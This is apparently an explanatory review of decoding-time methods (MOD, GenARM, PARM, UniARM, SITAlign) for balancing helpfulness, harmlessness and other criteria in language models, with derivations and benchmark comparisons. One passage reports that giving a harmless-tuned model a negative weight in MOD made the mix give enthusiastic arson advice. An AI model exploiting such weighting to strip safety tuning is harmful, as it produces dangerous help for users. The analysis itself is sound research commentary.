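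Chan and colleagues found the same effect with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for endings that suited both. Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", since "a" is a plausible next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan". They also scored 200 endings with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-ending product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

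Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several drafts in parallel. At intervals it copies drafts that score well under the whole-response product and drops those that score badly. With enough drafts, the results approach the exact distribution. The main experiments used 10 drafts, and for the product rule, closer approximations were mostly associated with higher accuracy. But 10 drafts need roughly 10 times the computation of one, on top of the computation added by running several models.

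### What the penalty has to do

Other penalties in the same family could replace the KL penalty. Each is an average of f(x) over responses y, weighted by the base model's probabilities, where x = π(y)/base(y) and f is a convex function. The KL penalty uses f(x) = x log x.

Shi and colleagues show that f must be a barrier function, meaning that its slope becomes infinite as x approaches zero. Near zero, lowering a response's probability further adds a larger penalty than any finite reward can offset, so the tuned model never rules out a response completely. Without a barrier function, the tuned models can lack the information needed for a compromise, as in the four-response example.

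The chi-squared penalty, f(x) = (x − 1)², is not a barrier, because its slope at zero is only −2. In the car example at λ = 5, a helpfulness model with this penalty gives A 73%, C 27% and B, the refusal, exactly 0%. These probabilities would be the same if the refusal's helpfulness were 0.1 or −100 instead of 0, so nobody could recover that score from the model.

A barrier is necessary for MOD to work, but not sufficient. Shi and colleagues' proof that the rewards can be recovered also requires f to be smooth and strongly convex. Several penalties other than KL qualify, and each leads to its own mixing rule. Forward KL, which reverses the roles of the two distributions, leads to a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities. For the three tokens above, this gives 27%, 47% and 27%, an even stronger preference for the token on which the models agree.

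### Averaging the parameters instead

Before MOD, the main way to combine tuned models was to average their parameters. *Rewarded soups* (2023) tunes a copy of the same starting model for each reward, multiplies every parameter by the user's weight for that copy and adds the results. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. MOD, as Lee and colleagues point out, has to run all the models for every token.

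The approach relies on the working hypotheses that the averaged model's reward on every criterion is at least the average of the original models' rewards, and that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. *Rewarded soups* includes a proof that both hold approximately in a simplified setting, where each reward decreases quadratically with distance from the parameters that maximize it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, show how rough the approximation can be even with quadratic rewards. Their toy model has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

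r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging the two solutions gives (2, 0), but the best point for the weighted reward is (2, −0.6). Averaging misses this point because it ignores that the second reward is four times as sensitive to y. The weighted reward is −3.5 at the averaged point and −2.6 at the best one. Changing the averaging coefficients can't fully make up the difference, since the best point isn't on the line between the two solutions.

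Bone Soup, a method from Xie and colleagues, reduces the error by tuning each model on a mixture of rewards. In their example, one model trains on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and the other on the reverse. Averaging the two models gives about (2, −0.58).

Real language models have billions of parameters and more complicated rewards, so Shi and colleagues looked for a counterexample that involves a neural network and a KL penalty. They used a tiny network with two layers and three possible outputs, and tuned three models to favour one output each. Averaging their parameters with coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ shrinks the parameters in both layers, and because the layers multiply, the outputs get scores of c₁², c₂² and c₃². For user weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal scores are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any number because only the differences matter. The coefficients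 would have to be the square roots of these scores, but no set of coefficients works because they must sum to one and the square roots sum to at least 1.39. Multiplying the three models' probabilities instead gives the ideal mix exactly.

In another test, Shi and colleagues changed a model's parameters without changing its behaviour. An attention layer, the part of a network that relates words to one another, multiplies together two sets of parameters called queries and keys, so flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. After they did this in the last two layers of one model, its outputs stayed the same, but averaging it with another model worked noticeably worse. The flip doesn't affect MOD, which uses only the models' outputs. Nobody would flip the signs in practice, and copies tuned from the same starting point usually stay similar enough to average, but the test shows that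 the success of averaging depends on how the models store what they have learned.

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the averaging. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when the separate models differ greatly, the merged one can do badly on every objective. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes choosing different merging coefficients for each layer and context instead of using one fixed set.

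### How errors in the tuned models carry over

The derivation assumes that each tuned model is exactly the ideal one for its reward, which training never achieves. Shi and colleagues therefore bound the damage. Let L be the largest gap, over all responses, between the logarithm of a tuned model's probability and that of the ideal model's. Let C be a limit on how far the tuned and ideal models are from the base model, measured by the KL divergence of the base model from each. The mix then falls short of the best possible value of the objective, λ × reward − KL, by at most

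2 × exp(C) × L.

They treat C as a small constant, because the penalty and early stopping keep tuned models close to the base model. But the exponential grows quickly. In the car example at λ = 5, C is about 1.55. If every probability is within 10% of its ideal value, L is about 0.095, and the bound allows a loss of about 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the perfect mix beats the base model by only 0.34, so the bound doesn't guarantee that mixing helps.

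The exponential factor is unnecessary. If every tuned model's log-probability is within L of the ideal, so is their weighted average, and the logarithm of the normaliser also shifts by at most L. The total loss is therefore at most 2L, however far the models are from the base model. In the example, this bound is 0.19, which is small enough to guarantee an improvement.

L limits how useful the bounds are for real models, because it covers the worst case over all responses, including very unlikely ones, and errors can add up along a text. If a model's probabilities are off by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, L reaches about 2 after 200 tokens. Both bounds are also for a decoder that samples from the exact whole-response mix, whereas MOD picks tokens one at a time. The theory explains why the product is the right target, but only experiments can show how close MOD gets to it.

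### The 2024 experiments

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with rewarded soups and with two methods that train a new model for every weighting, MORLHF and MODPO. MORLHF uses reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. MODPO trains on pairs of answers ranked by one criterion. It subtracts the other criteria's share of the weighted total and fits the remainder to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula. With the KL penalty, the ideal result of either method is the same product that MOD approximates. So where retraining does better, the likely causes are flaws in the tuned models that MOD combines and its token-by-token choice.

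The first task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama 2 7B, using one reward for the summary's quality and another for its faithfulness to the post. Across 11 weightings, MOD generally did better than rewarded soups and MORLHF.

The second task used the HH-RLHF conversations, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat rewarded soups on each pair of criteria, but MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. In a third experiment, with models tuned on safety data, MODPO did slightly better than MOD.

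The best-known figure is MOD's 12.8% improvement over rewarded soups when all three assistant criteria are weighted equally, with a weighted score of 0.44 against 0.39. The table below gives the results for all ten mixed weightings. The last column shows the highest weighted score any one of the three original models would get, calculated from the rewards Shi and colleagues report for it.

| Helpful, harmless, humour | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single model |
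|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmless) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmless) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpful) |
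| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpful) |

MOD beats rewarded soups at seven of the ten weightings. The three losses all come where helpfulness has a weight of at least 0.4.

The last column shows that at every weighting, one of the original models has a higher weighted score than either mix. For example, a user who cared equally about the three criteria and wanted the highest weighted sum would have done better with the humour model alone.

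This doesn't contradict the theory, because the ideal mix maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and the humour model may have moved further from the base model. The experiment can't settle whether it did, because Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's KL divergence directly. MOD picks a single text and doesn't define a distribution to sample from, so they offered sample responses as evidence that it stays close to the base model. Someone might also prefer MOD for its balance, since at equal weights it scores 0.15 for helpfulness and the humour model scores −0.11, but that person wants something other than the highest weighted sum.

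Shi and colleagues also tested MOD on undertrained models. They stopped training early on three versions of Mistral 7B, tuned for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and mixed them equally. With a KL penalty, MOD averaged 59.5 over five quality scores, compared with 57.8 for rewarded soups and 59.0 for the best single model. MOD also beat rewarded soups under three other penalties, but the best single model beat MOD under two of them. Evidently MOD still works with moderate training errors, though they can eliminate its advantage over the best single model.

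MOD can also handle weights outside the usual range, as long as they sum to one. A weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. Rewarded soups produced only the word "Start", repeated. Someone can therefore use a model tuned to be harmless to make another one harmful, which matters to a developer who plans to release such models separately.

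### Mixing models with different skills

MOD requires the models to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but they can differ in size and training. In the last experiment, Shi and colleagues combined three TÜLU 2 models: a 7-billion-parameter model for code and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other on general feedback. The tests covered reasoning, mathematical word problems, toxic output (where lower is better) and coding. The last three columns of the table show mixes, each headed by its weights on the code, safety and general models, in that order.

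| Test | Code model | Safety model | General model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 49.1 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 55.74 | 55 | 52.96 |
| Maths | 33 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Coding | 41.68 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 21.95 | 35.37 | 45.12 |

The mix that gave the code model three quarters of the weight beat that model on all four tests, including coding. All three mixes also did better at reasoning than any single model, which averaging whole responses could not have achieved.

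The comparison with the code model somewhat favours the mix, because the mix runs 33 billion parameters and the code model runs 7 billion. On maths, the 0.75 mix scored below both of the larger models.

Equal weights gave a coding score of 21.95, lower than any of the three models scored alone, even though the code model had a third of the weight and the other two could code a little. A likely explanation is that the models gave high probability to different ways of writing the same code, and their product favored tokens that fitted none of them. One wrong token can break a program. Since a third of the weight didn't preserve a third of the code model's advantage, a user would have had to try several weightings to find a good one. Shi and colleagues recommend MOD partly because such trials need no retraining.

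The derivation fits this experiment only loosely. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters have different base models, so the base probabilities don't cancel and the mix starts from a blend of those bases. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples also has no explicit reward, so Shi and colleagues have to assume that it optimises a hidden one.

Xie and colleagues object that MOD depends heavily on how good the separate models are and that holding them all in memory is expensive. Shi and colleagues suggest storing each tuned model as a small set of changes to a shared base. They also describe a cheaper variant for steering a large model, which tunes only copies of a smaller one:

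new probability of y ∝ large(y) / small(y) × small₁(y)^w₁ × small₂(y)^w₂ × …

Here small(y) is the small model before tuning, and the numbered models are its tuned copies. Dividing by the untuned model leaves only the changes that tuning made, and the formula applies those changes to the large model. Shi and colleagues derive this rule but report no experiment with it.

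## Guiding a frozen model with small reward models and user weights

Xu and colleagues' GenARM can use small models to steer a large one, like the less compute-intensive variant of MOD, but GenARM's small models are reward models from the start. Each criterion has its own reward model, and the user's weights set how strongly each one affects the next token.

### A reward for every token

Xu and colleagues avoid the need for a separate value function by giving the reward a different form. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives that response:

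reward of y = log π_r(token 1) + log π_r(token 2, given token 1) + …

Each term is the reward for one token. The model computes these terms for the whole vocabulary in a single run, as any language model does, so the decoder gets a score for every candidate token.

The training data are the usual ranked pairs. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β_r × [log π_r(better response) − log π_r(worse response)]),

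where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) turns a gap into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β_r × log-probability as the score. The developer picks the constant β_r, which sets how large a gap in log-probability corresponds to a given strength of preference. Nobody labels individual tokens, but training spreads the difference between two responses over their tokens. A model that Xu and colleagues trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

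GenARM's loss is almost the same as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for tuning language models on ranked pairs. DPO measures each probability relative to the base model's, but GenARM's loss leaves the base model out, so the same reward model can later guide different base models.

Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can represent any reward for complete responses, up to a constant for each prompt, even though log-probabilities can't be positive and the probabilities must sum to one. Exponentiating the reward, dividing by the sum over all responses and taking the logarithm gives a log-probability that differs from the original reward only by that constant, which ranked pairs can't determine anyway.

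During decoding, the reward models multiply the base model's probabilities:

new probability of a token ∝ base probability × π₁^(w₁/β) × π₂^(w₂/β) × …

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities from the reward models for the first and second criteria, w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights, and β is the coefficient on the KL penalty. The formula resembles MOD's, except that the base model's probability stays in the product with an exponent of 1.

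The proof covers complete responses, so this token-by-token rule, like MOD's, is only an approximation. Suppose that in the car example a reward model has learned helpfulness perfectly, with β and β_r both equal to 1. It gives the full answer A 51%, the guarded answer C 30% and the refusal B 19%. Because the base model gives all three the same probability, the ideal decoder should return them in those proportions. But the token rule multiplies the reward model's 81% for "You" by the base model's two thirds, and its 19% for "Sorry" by one third. After normalization, it refuses only 10% of the time. The rule double-counts the fact that "You" begins two of the three responses, because both models' probabilities already reflect it.

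### Small models guiding large ones

The approximation worked well in practice. Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM with one reward for overall quality, using a 7-billion-parameter (7B) base model and a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. It preferred GenARM's answer 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time. Against a model tuned with DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, about the same as ARGS, while Transfer Q* took 131 seconds even in a shortened version that continued each candidate by only 20 tokens.

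The reward model can also be much smaller than the model it guides, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Xu and colleagues trained a 7B reward model and used it to guide TÜLU 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the 70B model, this guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the untuned model and its DPO-tuned version, measured by win rate against the untuned 7B model. Measured by win rate against GPT-4 instead, the guidance closed about half the gap, or 60% after an adjustment for answer length. Tuning only the small model therefore takes much less training but loses some of the benefit of tuning the large one.

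Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, using PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a public collection of 10,000 ranked pairs with separate labels for each. The base model was Alpaca-7B, from 2023. GPT-4 compared answers to 500 prompts with the untuned model's answers, judging each criterion separately. GenARM achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups and did about as well as reinforcement learning that retrained the model for each weighting. The 7B reward models could also steer a compressed 65B version of Alpaca towards either criterion, but the researchers did not compare this with another method because they lacked the resources to train one at that size.

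The weights in this experiment did not sum to one. Xu and colleagues raised the coefficient on helpfulness from 0 to 1 while lowering the coefficient on harmlessness from 5 to 0. They had trained the helpfulness model with β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness model with β_r = 0.01. The effect of equal weights therefore depends on how the developer has scaled the reward models, much as the effect of MOD's weights depends on each tuned model's λ.

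### One reward model that takes the weights as input

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to GenARM. It needs a separate reward model for each criterion and has to run all of them for every token. Separately trained models may also conflict when the decoder adds their scores, producing text that doesn't match the user's weights.

The objection about cost is plainly right, but the objection about conflict needs more argument. If every reward model had learned its criterion exactly, the weighted sum of their scores would be the correct reward for a complete response. Training the models separately therefore does harm only when they are imperfect or when the rule for choosing tokens distorts the result.

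This could happen, for example, when the criteria disagree about a pair of answers. Suppose answer A is always labelled more helpful than B, and B more harmless than A. A helpfulness model trained alone can keep reducing its loss by widening the score gap in favour of A, and a harmlessness model can do the same in favour of B. No finite gap minimizes either loss, so the combined gap depends on when each training run stopped.

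PARM replaces the separate models with a single reward model that receives the weights as input. At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw random weights, compute the ranked-pair loss for each criterion, and take the weighted sum. For the pair above and weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the total loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. That corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the compromise is now well defined. But each label records only which response won, so the gap is the same whether B is slightly safer than A or far safer, and the weights act more like shares of a vote than like rates at which the user would trade one score for another.

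The remaining problem is how to make billions of parameters depend on two or three weights. Lin and colleagues build on the low-rank adapter, a common way to tune a large model cheaply. It leaves a layer's large matrix alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 4 and A 4 by 4,096, which comes to about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

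layer matrix = original matrix + s × B × W(α) × A,

where α is the user's weights, s is a fixed scale, and W(α) is 4 by 4 in this example. Only these 16 numbers have to change when the user changes the weights.

In the plain product BA, each column of B combines only with the matching row of A, which makes four combinations. With W in between, every column can combine with every row, which makes 16. Lin and colleagues prove that these combinations are independent as long as B and A have full rank. In general, an r × r matrix W gives r² directions of change instead of r.

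This makes the adapter more flexible as the weights vary, but not for any single setting of them. Once the weights are fixed, B × W is another thin matrix, so B × W × A is an ordinary low-rank adapter of the same size.

PARM's full adapter has two such products. One has a W shared by all users and meant for features that every criterion needs. The other has a W(α) that a linear layer computes from the user's weights. Because that layer is linear, equal weights on two criteria give exactly the average of the matrices for each criterion alone. PARM thus averages parameters much as rewarded soups does, but only within this small matrix, and it is trained on mixtures of criteria as well as the extremes.

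### Adjusting shared features

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026; not the Xie and colleagues behind Bone Soup) argue in *UniARM* that PARM's two parts aren't cleanly separated. The part shared by all users may learn features that matter to only one criterion, while the part that depends on the weights may miss features its criteria need. They call this entanglement and say it causes outputs that don't follow the user's weights.

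UniARM extracts one set of features for all criteria and then adjusts them. If h is the output of a layer with an ordinary shared adapter, the adjusted output is

(1 + γ) × h + η,

where γ and η are lists of numbers with one entry per feature. The first list makes features stronger or weaker, and the second shifts them up or down. Both come from the user's weights by way of short written descriptions of the criteria, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The model converts each description into a vector, averages the vectors using the weights, and computes γ and η from the result through another low-rank product. Software can fold these adjustments into the layer before decoding starts, so they add no time per token.

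Xie and colleagues also add a term to the training loss. For each random set of weights, they score both answers in a pair on every criterion and label the one with the higher weighted sum as the winner. This restores some of the information that PARM's loss ignores. Suppose A is 1 point more helpful than B but 5 points less harmless. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness favour B, because A gains 0.7 on helpfulness but drops 1.5 on harmlessness. PARM's loss would still favour A, since helpfulness has the larger weight.

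As evidence of entanglement, Xie and colleagues show how the scores of individual answers change with the weights. When a user asked how to vandalise a classroom, lowering PARM's helpfulness weight from 0.6 to 0.5 raised the answer's helpfulness score from 3.8 to 11.1. But UniARM's helpfulness score on the same prompt also rose, from −1.8 to 1.6, when its helpfulness weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2. Single answers are too noisy to identify the cause, and the main evidence for UniARM's design is averages over many prompts.

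### Measuring a set of trade-offs

Both papers run each decoder at many weightings and average the scores at each one. This gives one point per weighting, and both papers summarise the set of points with two measures.

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of results dominates, relative to a reference point that is worse than all of them. With two criteria, each result dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three criteria, it is a volume. If one weighting gives average scores of (3, 1), another gives (1, 3), and the reference point is (0, 0), each rectangle has an area of 3. They overlap in an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 5. Adding a balanced result at (2, 2) raises it to 6.

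A larger hypervolume can mean better scores or a wider spread of them. Hypervolume doesn't measure whether users got the trade-off they asked for, because swapping the results of two weightings leaves it unchanged.

The mean inner product is supposed to cover that. For each weighting, it multiplies the average score on each criterion by its weight and adds the products, then averages these sums over all the weightings. If weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give average scores of 3 and 1, and the reverse weights give 1 and 3, the mean inner product is 2.5. If the two pairs of scores are swapped, it falls to 1.5.

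It is still an imperfect measure of agreement with the weights. A decoder that ignored the weights and always scored (3, 3) would get 3. As in any weighted sum, the criterion with the widest range of scores has the most influence. In the sample answers from Xie and colleagues, harmlessness ranges from about −44 to 19, while helpfulness ranges only from about −6 to 14. Both measures depend on the scale of the scores, so their values can't be compared between experiments that used different scorers.

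### The safety experiments

Both papers used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K and 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, from only helpfulness to only harmlessness. They trained every reward model from Alpaca-7B and used these reward models to guide either Alpaca-7B or Alpaca-65B. Each table cell gives the hypervolume, then the mean inner product.

| Method | 7B base, Lin and colleagues | 7B base, Xie and colleagues | 65B base, Lin and colleagues | 65B base, Xie and colleagues |
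|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8, 1.40 | 68.5, 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 90.0, 2.15 | 88.7, 2.36 | 96.6, 2.94 (small-model variant) | – |
| GenARM | 99.3, 0.80 | 97.7, 1.78 | 114.8, 1.81 | 111.7, 1.99 |
| PARM | 113.4, 2.59 | 109.0, 2.75 | 121.7, 3.46 | 120.9, 3.52 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2, 3.58 | – | 131.8, 3.76 |

PARM beats GenARM in all four columns, and UniARM beats PARM in both columns where it appears. The size of PARM's lead is less certain. Lin and colleagues report a 224% improvement in mean inner product over GenARM with the 7B base. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison, GenARM scored 1.78 instead of 0.80, and the improvement was 54%. PARM and UniARM were also trained for two passes over the data, while each of GenARM's models was trained for one.

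*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, whose own decoder uses the same kind of token scores, reports that GenARM outperformed PARM on this dataset. GenARM's hypervolume was 111 against PARM's 103 with the 7B base, and 262 against 222 with the 65B base. Their mean inner products were nearly equal at 7B, and GenARM's was higher at 65B. The settings differed in several ways, including the adapter sizes and the length limit. PARM's advantage over separate reward models therefore seems to depend on details of training and decoding, and may not carry over to a new application.

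The papers' component tests help explain where the gains come from. When Lin and colleagues restricted W to rescaling the matching columns and rows, a single model reached a hypervolume of 101.8, barely above GenARM's 99.3, although its inner product was twice as high. Letting W mix columns and rows, with no part common to all users, raised the hypervolume to 104.4, and adding the common part raised it to 113.4. So joint training alone mostly improved agreement with the weights, while the common features accounted for most of the gain in hypervolume. UniARM's new adapter reached 123.5 without the extra loss term, and adding that term raised the result by 5.6 points.

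In experiments by Xie and colleagues, GenARM's hypervolume was 14% higher with a 65B base model than with a 7B one, but UniARM's was only 2% higher. The small reward model may largely determine how helpful and harmless the text is, whatever the size of the base model. The main reason to use a larger model is its knowledge, and these measures don't test whether that knowledge is still available under steering.

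### Three criteria and the cost of running them

The helpful-assistant experiments added humour as a third criterion and used HH-RLHF prompts with 36 weightings. Lin and colleagues used 1.1B reward models to guide Llama 2 7B Chat, while Xie and colleagues used 7B reward models to guide a 13B TÜLU 2 model. The hardware and text lengths also differed, so readers can compare methods only within the same experiment.

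| Experiment and method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B guiding 7B, 512 tokens: MOD, small-model variant | 42.9 | 0.92 | 59.0 |
| 1.1B guiding 7B, 512 tokens: GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 | 48.4 |
| 1.1B guiding 7B, 512 tokens: PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 | 39.0 |
| 7B guiding 13B, 128 tokens: GenARM | 97.4 | 1.07 | 18.6 |
| 7B guiding 13B, 128 tokens: PARM | 119.2 | 1.21 | 8.7 |
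| 7B guiding 13B, 128 tokens: UniARM | 125.6 | 1.34 | 8.7 |

In the first experiment, PARM's hypervolume was nearly twice GenARM's. Both made a single pass over the training data, so longer training can't explain the difference.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, replacing three separate reward models with one reduced the measured time by only 19%, because the 7B base model has to run either way and takes most of the time. They describe a single reward model as k times faster than k separate ones, which would mean three times faster here. The time fell by more than half in Xie and colleagues' experiment, which used larger reward models. A single model also has a third as many trainable parameters as three separate ones (1.5 million instead of 4.6 million in the smaller experiment).

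### Where the labels and the scores come from

Xie and colleagues used publicly available reward models to label the better answer in each training pair on each criterion, and scored the generated text with the same kind of reward model. The practice goes back to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which introduced MODPO. Its synthetic experiments used two reward models, trained on a full collection of human preferences, to relabel a 10,000-pair subset and later to score the models trained on that subset.

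Lin and colleagues use the same set-up and also call their scoring models "oracles". Their paper is less clear about where the training labels came from. PKU-SafeRLHF-10K has its own labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but HH-RLHF has none for humour, so at least the humour labels very likely came from a reward model.

This arrangement fairly tests how well a decoder optimises for a known target, since every method in a comparison learns from the same labels. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer the results. If the scoring model rates long answers too highly, a decoder that reproduces this error more closely gets a higher score. All the evidence that UniARM outperforms PARM comes from such comparisons. Xu and colleagues' test of GenARM against rewarded soups doesn't have this overlap, because the training labels came with the dataset and GPT-4 judged the answers.

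## Maximising one criterion subject to thresholds on the others

With user weights, a decoder always seeks more of every criterion. If it puts a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness, it will keep trading helpfulness for harmlessness even when the answer is already safe. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* instead builds on satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's 1956 idea that people often look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Chehade and colleagues' decoder, SITAlign, maximises one criterion and only requires each of the others to reach a threshold.

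To test whether harmlessness has a "good enough" level, the researchers used the language model Zephyr-7B-β to answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model from the Skywork family scored the answers, and the scores ranged from −36 to 0. They split this range into six equal parts, took the same number of answers from each (apparently 20) and used GPT-4 to label which ones were harmless. GPT-4 labelled more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 as harmless. The researchers conclude that a decoder can aim for a harmlessness score of −12 and, once it reaches that, focus on helpfulness.

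### From a threshold to a multiplier

At every token, SITAlign looks for next-token probabilities π that maximise

(average helpfulness value under π) − β × KL(π, base),

subject to

average harmlessness value under π ≥ t.

Here t is the threshold, and each further criterion adds another line with its own.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the threshold with a price, called a multiplier and written μ (mu) here. It is the amount of helpfulness the decoder will give up for one more point of harmlessness. If the decoder would meet the threshold anyway, the price is zero. Otherwise the price rises until the average just reaches the threshold. The solution is the usual exponential rule, with the multiplier as the weight on harmlessness:

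new probability of a token = base probability × exp([helpfulness value + μ × harmlessness value] / β) / normaliser.

In the car example, suppose the user wants average harmlessness of at least 0.4, with β = 0.2 (equivalent to λ = 5). As before, "You" scores 0.725 for helpfulness and 0.225 for harmlessness, and "Sorry" scores 0 and 1. Without a threshold, the decoder picks "You" 98.7% of the time, and average harmlessness is 0.24. A multiplier of 0.80 lowers that share to 77% and raises average harmlessness to 0.4.

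After "You", the decoder chooses between the full answer A and the guarded answer C. A scores 0 for harmlessness and C scores 0.45, so the decoder must pick C 89% of the time, which takes a new multiplier of 2.15. Over many runs the user gets A 9% of the time, C 69% and the refusal 23%. Average harmlessness is 0.54, well above what the user asked for, and average helpfulness is 0.40. A single threshold on average harmlessness over whole responses would have allowed helpfulness of 0.58. The token-by-token version is stricter because every step has to meet the threshold, even when other branches are safe enough to make up for it.

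SITAlign repeats four steps for each token:

1. Draw ten candidate tokens from a starting model, usually one already tuned for the main criterion.
2. Estimate each candidate's value on each criterion with Transfer Q*, in which a tuned model completes the response and a reward model scores it.
3. Compute a multiplier for each threshold.
4. Reweight the ten candidates with the formula above and sample one.

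With two criteria, a 200-token answer needs about 4,000 completions.

The third step normally takes an iterative search, which would be too slow to run at every token. The exact multiplier minimises β log Z(μ) − μt, where Z(μ) is the normaliser. Chehade and colleagues approximate this function with a quadratic around zero, whose minimum has a formula. The approximation can work well; for the first token in the car example, it gives 0.81, and the exact value is 0.80.

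Their derivation drops the logarithm and the factor β when approximating the objective. For the same token, the resulting formula gives a negative multiplier, which the method sets to zero, so the threshold has no effect. Adding a constant to all the scores and to the threshold also changes the formula's result, although the exact multiplier stays the same. If the experiments used the formula as printed, changing the threshold shifted the trade-off but did not enforce a minimum. No multiplier can meet the threshold when all ten candidates would lead to scores below it.

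Two theorems bound how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal decoder. Both measure the shortfall on a combined score, which is helpfulness minus the KL penalty, plus μ times the margin by which harmlessness exceeds its threshold. The first theorem assumes perfect multipliers and covers errors in the values. It shows that the shortfall is at most α times the divergence between the ideal decoder and the base model, minus a nonnegative term, where α is the penalty coefficient used to tune the models that complete the responses. The shortfall is therefore small if α is small or the ideal decoder stays close to the base model.

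The second theorem, which covers errors in the multipliers, is much weaker. Its proof relies on a bound the paper calls trivial, that the estimated and exact multipliers can't differ by more than the largest size a multiplier can have. This bound doesn't depend on the quadratic approximation, so it would hold even for a decoder that set every multiplier to zero. A small loss on the combined score also doesn't guarantee that the response meets its threshold, since extra helpfulness can offset a shortfall in harmlessness.

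### Three comparisons with MOD

Chehade and colleagues tested SITAlign on three tasks.

| Data | Base model | Maximised | Threshold on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| HH-RLHF | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on one criterion at a time and compared it with the baseline model's answer. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the steered answer did at least as well as the baseline's. The researchers chose thresholds of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour so that each constrained criterion had a win-tie rate of 50%.

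SITAlign beat MOD, which combines tuned models using weights set by the user, on the maximised criterion in all three tasks. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 10% higher when the threshold was on humour. When a user asked which tools would be needed to dismember a body, MOD declined and asked the user not to raise such questions. SITAlign also declined, but suggested a funeral director or medical examiner for anyone who needed to deal with human remains legally.

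However, MOD scored higher on harmlessness, the constrained criterion, so the two decoders made different trade-offs and the result doesn't show that thresholds do better on both criteria. Putting more weight on helpfulness should also have made MOD more helpful and less harmless. A fair comparison would run MOD at many weights and compare the decoders' helpfulness at equal harmlessness.

The 50% standard is also lenient because ties count in the decoder's favour. A decoder exactly as harmless as the baseline would score above 50%. When a decoder scores 50%, GPT-4 has rated its answers less harmless than the baseline's on half the prompts.

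The tests with other thresholds are better evidence for satisficing. Raising the threshold improved the constrained criterion slightly at first and then hardly at all, while the maximised criterion kept getting worse. This is consistent with the idea that, beyond some point, more harmlessness isn't worth the loss on the maximised criterion. But the same pattern would appear if none of the ten candidates was more harmless than the one already chosen.

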